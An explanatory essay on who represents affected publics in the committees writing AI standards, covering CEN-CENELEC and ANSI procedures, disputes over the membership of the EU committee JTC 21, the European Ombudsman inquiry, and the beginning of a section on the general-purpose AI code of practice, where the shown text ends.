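# Who speaks for affected publics when industry committees set AI safety requirements

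## How standards committees work and who is meant to speak for the public

A technical standard is a written set of requirements for a product, process or organisation. It might specify how a window pane may break, how a firm should test its software or what a manual must contain. Public authorities write some standards, but private bodies write most of them, through committees of experts who negotiate a text until they reach general agreement. Standards are formally voluntary, but legislators, buyers and judges rely on them so heavily that many work almost like regulation. Committees are now writing standards for artificial intelligence. In Europe, they are working out the details of requirements on risk management, data and accuracy that the EU's AI Act states only in general terms.

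In every field, most of the experts on standards committees come from industry, according to *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC. This is because companies know the technology and gain most from a standard they can meet. The affected public is far larger and includes anyone who bears the effects of a product, whether or not they bought it, use it or belong to any organisation. A public-interest representative is a delegate who speaks for some part of that public, such as consumers or workers, and not for a company that must comply with the standard. A delegate's influence depends first on the committee's procedure.

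### From proposal to publication

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of Europe's standards outside telecommunications. Their members are 34 national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the UK. A hypothetical standard for software that scores people who apply to rent a flat illustrates the process. Landlords buy the software, and its scores affect whether applicants get a flat. A consumer representative wants every rejected applicant to be told the reasons.

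A project starts with a proposal. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), an idea from within one country goes through that country's national body, while the European Commission, existing committees and European trade, professional or scientific organisations can propose work directly. The members vote on the proposal, and at least five national members must commit to taking part. Since February 2026, CEN has used a weighted vote for amendments and revisions as well. The consumer representative has no vote at this stage, although the decision can exclude measures that would protect consumers. For example, if the members approve a scope that covers only the statistical accuracy of the scores, a notice to applicants falls outside the project.

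A working group then writes the draft. National bodies appoint its experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and organisations with observer status in the parent committee may also appoint experts. An outside representative has the most opportunity to influence the standard at this stage, because they can propose wording and argue for it on the same terms as an engineer from a software firm.

The draft goes up to the technical committee, which consists of national delegations of up to three people each. A delegation must present a national view that "takes account of all interests affected by the work", so a tenants' association can in principle get its point into the German position without travelling to Brussels. CEN-CENELEC steers outside groups towards this national route. Commission officials and European interest groups attend as observers, who can argue but cannot vote. The chair,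 who also has no vote, must seek unanimity, then consensus, and judges whether consensus exists. Without consensus, a majority of the national members can still send the draft forward, with any sustained opposition recorded.

The public enquiry comes next. The national bodies open the draft to comment in their countries for 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks in time, and also vote on it. The committee must decide what to do about each comment. It can have a working group sort the comments but remains responsible for the outcome, and if it holds a meeting on them, it should make attendance as easy as it can for the people who sent them. As CEN (2025) describes it, the duty to reply in Article 4 of the EU's standardisation regulation covers comments from other standards bodies, the Commission and the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association, but not comments from members of the public,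 such as tenants.

The procedure ends with a Formal Vote of the national bodies. In CEN, a standard passes if at least 55 per cent of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. For work that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for a core class of them. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes this change to a 2022 amendment of EU law. The national bodies can only vote yes or no, because nobody can change the text at this stage apart from editorial corrections and rare exceptions. Late comments are held until the next review, which may be five years away. Once the standard passes, the national bodies normally have six months to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own.

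That last stage, the Formal Vote, will drop from eight weeks to four in late 2026 under the changes in CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. From early 2027, a draft that passes the enquiry will go straight to publication unless the committee has agreed technical changes. Standards should appear sooner, but accepting a technical comment from a consumer group will trigger an extra ballot, which a committee can avoid by rejecting the comment and publishing at once. In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, on the CEN-CENELEC website, the consumer body warns in general terms that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness.

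In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the private organisations that write standards. An accredited organisation announces a project and lists the interest categories it expects to involve. A notice that ANSI (2026) carried in July, for a proposed energy rating for walls, listed producers, specifiers, users and general interest. People from these categories then form the committee that votes, so a consumer delegate who gets a seat can vote, whereas Annex III organisations in Europe cannot. The public can also comment. Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (2026) reported a 45-day window for two standards from a woodworking machinery committee. ANSI's procedures also entitle objectors to a written answer with reasons.

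### How a voluntary document gains force

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only broad "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards. The European Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows the standard counts as complying with the matching parts of the law, as the Commission explained in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show the authorities that it meets the law's requirements, and following the standard is often cheaper.

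In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott*, a dispute over defective crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it found an overriding public interest in letting people read such standards. The Commission takes the view that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, because a standard has no legal effect before citation, and that minutes and experts' contributions can therefore stay confidential. That reading is defensible, but it means that, apart from the enquiry draft, the public gains a right to see the text only after the main decisions have been made.

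The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object after citation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also adopt common specifications where standards are missing or inadequate. These powers may help a delegate who has no vote, because a committee that expects the Commission to refuse its standard has a reason to listen to that delegate.

American law has no general equivalent, but a private standard can gain legal force there in several ways. A regulator can write it into a rule. The federal safety rule for architectural glass refers to a private standard, ANSI Z97.1, and the manufacturer Eastman notes in *ANSI Z97.1-2026* that the regulator still cites the 2015 edition although a 2026 edition is out. A stricter clause that a delegate secures in a new edition may therefore not be enforceable yet. Buyers and insurers can also make conformity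 a condition of a contract. In a negligence case, a court can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they lacked working radios, and a federal appeals court held that a whole industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

### What the rules promise

Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from a major interest. It does not require unanimity, and it does not give a consumer group a veto. In CEN and CENELEC, the chair decides whether an interest is major and an objection important, and the majority vote remains available if agreement fails.

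Article 5 of EU Regulation 1025/2012 also requires the European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the appropriate representation and effective participation of small firms, consumers, and environmental and social interests. Annex III sets the conditions for EU grants to one European organisation representing each of these groups. The four are Small Business Standards (SBS), ANEC for consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a slide deck for committee officers, they can observe any technical committee, place experts in any working group and comment at both voting stages.

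They alone can also attach a formal opinion, favourable or unfavourable, to a draft. Every voter sees the opinion while the ballot is open, but it does not count towards the result. In its own part of the slides, ETUC calls the opinion "nice to have" with "limited teeth" and reports making very little use of it. The national bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does not have 34 experts to put one in each. ETUC's automatic place is also limited to the European level. ISO, the international standards organisation, does not offer one, although CEN can adopt ISO's texts as European standards.

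ANEC and BEUC complain that access differs from effective participation, since a standards body can open every meeting to consumer groups and still disregard what they say. Article 5 requires standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation that is effective. The two organisations want firmer rights, including the right to chair a technical committee. The rules may well change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal as easier for open-source groups to use. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes clearer deadlines, a clarified role for common specifications and an aim of cutting the average time to set a standard from six years to four. SBS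 and two other small-business organisations responded on 3 December, in *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), by calling for stronger representation of small firms.

In the United States, ANSI's long-standing criterion for balance is that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety standards, or a majority on other committees. A developer that misses this target must look for more participants, but the shortfall alone does not stop the work. Developers still write the limit into their procedures. AARST (2026), which develops standards on radon in buildings, applies the one-third limit to the committees for all its standards, but words it as something they "should" meet.

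Whether the public is represented then depends on how the developer defines the categories. If manufacturers, installers and retailers each hold a third of the seats, the committee meets the numerical requirement even though the people at risk have no seat. ANSI's list of stakeholders for a proposed standard on repairing medical devices included manufacturers, regulators, hospital technology staff and repair firms, but no patients. ANSI's notice for a cash-machine standard does include a "Consumer" category, but the stakeholders it lists are banks, armoured carriers, machine makers and software providers, so "consumer" apparently refers to the banks.

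### Who may speak for people who are not in the room

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin distinguished between being authorized by people and accountable to them, resembling them, and acting in their interest. Delegates on standards committees tend to represent people in only one of these ways.

ANEC's claim to speak for consumers rests on a mandate from national consumer organisations. To qualify under Annex III, a consumer organisation needs their backing in at least two thirds of the member states. That is a real test, but it makes ANEC accountable to consumers only indirectly. Tenants, for example, don't vote on what ANEC's expert says about rental software. Trade unions are more directly accountable, because their members elect the leadership and can remove it. But unions put their members first, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring program may not belong to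 one.

An academic who studies discrimination in scoring systems has expertise but is not accountable to anyone. Someone who lost a flat because of a score knows the harm first-hand, but may struggle to turn that knowledge into a clause an auditor can check, and cannot know how typical the experience is. Expertise probably counts most in a working group, because the work is proposing text. But it is also the qualification that gives a company the least reason to believe a demand comes from the public.

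All four claims work best for groups that are already organised. Annex III provides for small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The applicant for a flat fits none of these categories well, because the landlord is the software's customer. People whose benefits claims an agency scores, and defendants whose risk of reoffending a court estimates by computer, fit even less well. ANEC could take up such a case and perhaps would, but it has no duty to.

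The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which rests on a small number of interviews, recommended widening the Annex III categories and funding more groups. It said this was unlikely to be enough, because standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law. ANEC and BEUC would keep the definition of fundamental rights out of harmonised standards, but someone must still decide what those rights require of an AI system. The AI Act proposal called for an "appropriate level of accuracy" in biometric identification, and until lawmakers or a committee turn that into a test, each company chooses its own. Keeping that decision out of the committee helps the people whom a system misidentifies only if a public authority makes it instead.

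### Telling influence from presence

Influence means a change in a standard, or in practice, that would probably not have happened without the representative. Identifying it requires asking whether the representative raised the demand, whether the draft changed, whether the change remained in the published standard, and whether anyone then acted differently.

In the invented case, the representative proposes that the software must send every rejected applicant the main reasons. The working group accepts this over the objections of two vendors. During the enquiry, three national bodies complain about the cost, so the committee rewrites the clause to give reasons only on request, and CEN publishes that version. Two years later, a survey of 200 landlords finds that only six have ever sent such a notice, mostly because applicants do not know they can ask. A researcher who checked only whether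 the working group accepted the proposal would have recorded a success, even though the published standard kept only part of it and landlords' practice hardly changed.

Even the second yes is uncertain, because the committee might have added the clause without the representative's request. One of the vendors may already have been sending reasons to applicants in another country and been ready to propose the clause, or a Commission official may have hinted that a draft without it would fail the assessment. The representative may also have had an effect that no table of comments records, if the vendors left a worse clause out of their first draft because they expected the representative to oppose it.

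Nobody can rerun a committee with one member missing, so evidence of a public delegate's influence has to be indirect. Successive drafts with dated comments can show who first asked for a change and who else wanted it. A similar committee without a public delegate offers a rough comparison. Opponents' admissions that they gave way are good evidence, and a clause is better evidence if it costs companies money.

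Much of this material is hard to get in Europe. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within their own system. Under their code of conduct, participants who pass on what they heard are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. On 27 November 2026 the ombudsman called for more openness about the AI standards, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The regulation the Commission proposed in October would require standards bodies to publish a list of the stakeholders taking part in each standard, according to the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026). Tracing a particular clause to one of those stakeholders would still require the drafts and comments.

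## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

Most harmonised standards deal with physical hazards, such as the flammability of toys. JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, also has to deal with fundamental rights, including protection against discrimination. The CEN-CENELEC web page *Artificial Intelligence* gives its membership as over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, in five working groups. The European Commission considers civil society clearly better represented there than in the work on other safety laws, so if public-interest representatives can't change the text in JTC 21, they will probably struggle in an ordinary committee.

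### What the committee has to write, and by when

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. It issued a revised request in 2025, after the AI Act had become law. The standards cover systems the Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assists a court. For most of these systems, the company assesses its own compliance, so no outside body checks its interpretation of a vague clause before the product goes on sale.

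Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until what remains is "acceptable", but leaves open what counts as acceptable. If a program that ranks job applicants puts women below equally qualified men, a standard could set the largest difference it allows, or it could tell the provider to measure the difference and record why it accepts it. The first option would bind companies far more tightly, but a private committee would then have decided how much discrimination is tolerable. Sebastian Hallensleben, as chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to prefer the second kind of rule, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

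The committee is late with the standards, which the Commission wanted in 2025. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so only at the end of October 2025. In February 2026, the Commission reported that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal, so no company could rely on one for a presumption of conformity.

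The delay has also pushed back the law's timetable. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates: 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. A slow committee is therefore bad for the public too, because a rejected job applicant has to wait longer for the Act's protection.

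### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, compiled its own in early 2025 for *Bias baked in*. Its researchers found 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for those who said they worked on JTC 21 or whom others' posts clearly described as involved. A few more came from sources such as conference profiles.

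| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Seventy-eight people, or 55 per cent, came from companies or consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM. Most European companies had one representative each.

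The European Commission, however, told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to the committee's own survey. The committee's Inclusiveness task group launched the survey on 14 March 2025, asking about the experts' nationality, gender and the interests they represented.

Much of the gap comes from the categories, and both counts could be correct for the same people. The 9 per cent in the first count is civil society alone, and adding academia and think tanks raises it to 25 per cent. If the remaining 29 people all came from public authorities or were independent, the total would be 65 people, or 45 per cent. The combined group would then pass half if just seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, as a self-employed consultant might well do. Corporate Europe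 Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, and noted that consultants need not publicly declare whose interests they are paid to represent.

The samples differ as well. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise standards work and civil servants have much less of one, so Corporate Europe Observatory seems optimistic in seeing no reason to suspect bias in who mentions JTC 21 online. Its sample of 143 people also covered only part of the committee, which the Commission then put at more than 200 experts. The questionnaire may be biased the other way, because a trade union representative chairs the task group that sent it, and experts who care about representation had more reason to answer. The Commission did not give the ombudsman the number of replies or separate figures for the four groups, and the results are on an internal platform.

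In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission (2025) had acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants", and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. That statement and the questionnaire are only two months apart, so a change in membership is unlikely to explain the difference.

The smaller figure is more informative about who speaks for the affected public. A ministry official may want light rules for the country's AI firms, and an academic answers to nobody outside the university. Some officials and academics will argue for the people an AI system scores or ranks, but the combined figure does not show how many.

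### Why a headcount misses most of the influence

A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each of them and send an expert from each to JTC 21. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. One experienced participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen one company's experts from different countries defend each other's comments. Working groups proceed by consensus, so agreement among one company's experts can be mistaken for wide agreement.

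Few committee members write the standards. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five do the writing. A draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for a long time. A company that already has an internal policy, such as one on testing its models, can submit it, and the others then negotiate over its wording. The company has less to change if the standard stays close to its policy.

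*Generative AI and international standardization* contrasts companies' full-time standards experts with civil society delegates, who often fit the work around other duties and may struggle to find travel money. The full-time experts know the committees' complicated procedures and find it easier to advance their employer's agenda.

National delegations make the formal decisions, but the national committees behind them include few representatives of the public. Using the membership lists that some countries publish, Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4 per cent of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. These figures are stronger evidence than the anonymous testimony because anyone can check them. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation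 must present the position agreed at home rather than their employer's, but usually has the time and standing to shape the national position beforehand.

Much of the text also comes from outside Europe. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have their own AI committee, SC 42, where participants described large technology companies as even more dominant. According to a progress chart JTC 21 published in 2024, more than a third of its planned standards closely resembled ISO and IEC ones. Company representatives had edited six of the seven international texts for which the chart listed an editor. A consumer delegate who joins in Brussels may therefore be amending a document whose main ideas were settled years earlier, in a committee that did not automatically admit consumer groups.

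### What the public-interest groups did

The Inclusiveness task group is public-interest representatives' clearest contribution to JTC 21. The trade union confederation ETUC and the small-business body SBS proposed it, and it began work in January 2023. ETUC has chaired it throughout, and ANEC, which represents consumers, later supplied a co-chair. The group meets monthly, and attendees include Commission officials and a few industry representatives. After the 2025 questionnaire, it proposed several measures to make the work more inclusive, but these too are on the internal platform.

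The group also helps to produce a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the ombudsman. In November, for instance, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covered the Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents. A small organisation that cannot attend every meeting can use such notices to decide where to take part, but the notices do not by themselves change the text of a standard.

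ANEC has placed experts in all the working groups drafting the standards, and in April 2025 it held the first meeting of its task force on AI and consumers. ETUC takes part in several working groups. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work. Several organisations without a guaranteed place under EU law are also active, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. Equality bodies in particular deal with people whom the Annex III categories miss.

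SBS has the strongest formal position because it provides the convenor, or chair, of Working Group 2, which is drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The convenor decides when the group has reached consensus, which gives an Annex III organisation procedural power over three central texts. But SBS represents small firms, some of which sell AI systems and will have to comply with the standards. Small firms and the public may both object when a multinational's internal policy becomes the draft, though they are likely to disagree when a safeguard costs money, such as a requirement to test hiring software separately for each group of applicants.

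Taking part was difficult even for those who got in. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting everyone's feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. Civil society delegates nevertheless told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. Dornier was more cautious, saying that the impact would become clear only after the vote.

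### Two demands in the drafts

Two disputes show how far such claims can be tested. Both concern ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing how an organisation uses and develops AI. Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it as the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that already followed 42001 would then have had little more to do.

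The first dispute was about the meaning of risk. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights. For a company that sells software for screening job applicants, a lawsuit is an organisational risk, but the rejection of qualified applicants because of their ethnicity may barely count as one if nobody finds out. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that the international definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until the question came up in JTC 21.

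Critics did demand that the risk standards address harm to people. The published account does not identify who first raised the demand, and the expert who described it remained anonymous. Corporate Europe Observatory's account implies that JTC 21 did not adopt the international definition, which would be a substantial change from the texts it started with. The risk management standard is not yet final, so that change may not survive, and there can be no evidence yet that it has led any company to manage risk differently.

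The second dispute concerned the quality management standard as a whole. Supporters of 42001 wanted to adopt it. Opponents objected that it deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. After more than a year of delay, the experts agreed to start a separate European project and go through the text line by line, following the international standard where they could and departing from it where the Act required. The result was prEN 18286, a quality management system standard whose title includes the words "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The draft clearly changed on this point, and the change lasted at least until the public enquiry. Some participants suspected large companies of deliberately causing the delay to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no direct evidence.

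Both results favour the affected public, but the available evidence does not show that either depended on civil society. The European Commission had also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. If JTC 21 had adopted the standard unchanged, the Commission would presumably have refused to cite it, so the committee had a strong reason to write its own text whether or not a consumer or union delegate asked for one. Public-interest representatives may still have made the problem visible earlier or improved the new wording.

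The Commission also intervenes through seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. They do not draft, but they explain what the Act requires and warn experts about text that would fail the final assessment. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards against a checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. When the Commission says that a clause is too vague to check, a committee can't ignore it as easily as it can a consumer delegate making the same criticism.

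That checklist does not always favour the public. One criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This gives the public grounds to object to a standard that only requires a company to have a policy. But a committee could also use it to reject a union's demand that a provider consult workers before selling monitoring software to their employer, because consultation is a duty on the company. Another criterion discourages standards from interpreting the law, although a committee can hardly make "acceptable" risk testable without doing so.

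Giorgi expressed ETUC's concerns about discrimination as practical questions, such as who gets the data, whether there is a report and who reads it. These would make good test cases, because if the final standard named the report's recipient, that specific provision could be traced back through the drafts. For now, only an insider could trace it.

### What the experts told researchers

When committee comments are not public, interviews are the next best evidence. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, combines interviews with JTC 21 experts, conducted with help from Hélène Herman, and fieldwork that included Mélanie Gornet's own participation in CEN-CENELEC's work. The interviews covered the experts' backgrounds, how the committee reaches consensus, the role of the Commission and of international standards, and what the experts would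 change. This design suits the study of how influence works, but it can't establish how often a particular group wins, because the experts describe their own experience and their accounts are not checked against successive drafts.

Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated, because they struggled to find the time and money for the work. A team can divide up the working groups, follow parallel meetings and keep arguing for a comment when one member is away, while a lone delegate has to choose which meetings to attend and may miss the one where others delete a sentence the delegate fought to include.

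The interviews also showed that the technical specialists were confused about ethics and fundamental rights while under pressure to deliver good standards on time. A human rights organisation could supply the knowledge the engineers lack, but it may have limited opportunity to do so. Gornet found that standards bodies were keeping their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. She warned that the "AI Trustworthiness framework", which she regarded as the main standard for compliance with the Act, could largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements.

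A delegate can therefore win an argument and gain very little. If an equality organisation persuades a working group to write that providers "should consider fairness throughout development", the wording may well survive to publication, because companies can comply at almost no cost, for example by holding a meeting. Gornet proposes writing standards for specific uses, so that the committee can say what fairness requires of, for example, a system that ranks job applicants. That would make the requirements easier to test, but it would also multiply the committees that a small organisation has to follow.

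The experts disagreed about whether the process is too complex or newcomers just need time to learn it, and about whether industry's presence makes standards practical or puts them under company control. An earlier paper from the same project, *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024), reported agreement that the system is hard to understand, that it lacks experts for AI and that diplomacy matters a great deal. Because people outside civil society share this view, the complaints about access are hard to dismiss as coming only from the side that lost.

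### How the effort to save time affected comments and votes

By autumn 2025, the delay had become a problem for the law itself, and the Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. In October, their technical boards adopted exceptional measures for the AI standards. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 could finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for consultation. A standard that passed its enquiry vote could then be published without a separate Formal Vote.

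The first measure moves the writing from an open working group to a smaller one. Most experts then see only a nearly finished draft and have to argue for changes to it, and the deadline counts against every substantial change. The natural candidates for the small group were people who were already active and could free up time at short notice, and large companies have more such people.

Dropping the Formal Vote matters less for the wording, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a standard after seeing how the committee dealt with the enquiry comments. ETUC and ANEC also lose one of the two ballots to which they can attach a formal opinion. The public enquiry becomes the decisive stage for everyone outside the committee, because if the committee weakened a safeguard afterwards, a consumer organisation would have no later vote at which to persuade national bodies to reject the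 standard.

There is a reasonable case for the measures. Without standards, companies have to interpret the Act themselves, which a large provider with a legal department can do more easily than a small one. Long negotiations also wear out a delegate with no travel budget sooner than a company team. The Commission told the ombudsman that it was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay, and that it had no plans at that stage for common specifications. Guidance might arrive sooner than standards, but the Commission would write it without the working groups where ANEC and ETUC have a place.

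The Commission had pushed JTC 21 towards stricter texts, but it also pressed the committee to finish quickly. Public-interest representatives can therefore rely on its support only for making the standards match the Act.

### The complaint to the ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, the complaint was against the Commission, for not making them more open. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

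The legal argument combined two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott*, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law partly because the Commission requests the standard, subjects the work to "detailed monitoring" and gives the result its legal effect by citing it. In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, but in 2024 the Court put access to the law first. Corporate Europe Observatory extended this reasoning to how standards are written, arguing that if the finished standard is law and the Commission plays a central part in making it, the process should meet the same requirements of openness and accountability as lawmaking.

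The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

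In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work and assess the results. It pointed to its officials in JTC 21, its review of the drafts and the reports that CEN and CENELEC must submit every six months, which include how they have helped societal groups take part. But it said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It also argued that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing the preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

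The argument from legal effect does not fully support the Commission's position, because a bill before Parliament has no legal effect either, and EU law still gives the public wide access to legislative documents. In *De Capitani* (2018), the EU's General Court rejected a general presumption of secrecy for the working tables that Parliament and the Council use in closed negotiations. Standards bodies can answer that they are not legislatures and that they get part of their income from selling their texts. That is a serious argument for protecting the drafts, but a weak one for protecting a list of who works for whom, since nobody would buy the list in place of a standard.

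The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise. That may be true, but publishing the names of the experts' employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission's only response about publishing them was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

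Anjinho did not think the reply settled the matter. On 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying its monitoring. She also noted that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

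On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's official summary of the case, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation. She also stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions for doing so.

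Those suggestions do not bind the Commission, let alone CEN and CENELEC, but the inquiry may have had a more practical effect. In August 2025, the Commission responded to a request for the experts' affiliations by saying that it held no such documents. It later obtained documents from the standards bodies for the ombudsman to inspect, and EU access rules cover any document an institution holds, including those it received from others. If the Commission kept a list of affiliations, it can no longer give that answer. To refuse a new request, it would have to argue that commercial interests or personal data outweigh the public's interest in knowing who writes the standards, and a court could then decide the question that the 2024 judgment left open.

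## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Besides the high-risk systems that JTC 21 deals with, the AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. For these models, the EU turned first to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and nearly 1,000 people could comment.

### Why the EU chose a code

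Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations on the Act. They chose a code because formal standardisation was too slow, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and called for a finished code nine months later, when most standards committees would still be drafting.

Some of the duties, such as having a copyright policy, apply to almost every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact because of the model's reach or its effects on public health,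 safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Much of the argument over the code was about how many of those effects a provider should have to assess.

Following the code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) said that adherence would not be conclusive evidence, and described the code as a temporary measure until harmonised standards exist. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

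The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They wrote the text, read the comments and decided what to change. Unlike the procedure at CEN and CENELEC, this one had no national delegations or votes. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judged whether the code was adequate.

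This removed one disadvantage that public-interest groups have in Europe, since a rights organisation did not need allies in the national standards bodies. But it also had no equivalent of the places that ANEC and ETUC have in CEN's working groups. Companies could not vote either, but they had an advantage because the code was voluntary and would be nearly worthless if they refused to sign. One civil society representative said that without their signatures it would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources".

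### From the call for participants to the final text

The AI Office invited people to take part on 30 July 2024 and ran a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. The kick-off meeting on 30 September had nearly 1,000 participants. They included model providers, companies that build on the models, industry associations, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts, according to the European Commission's March 2025 web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Most of them belonged to one of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had approved.

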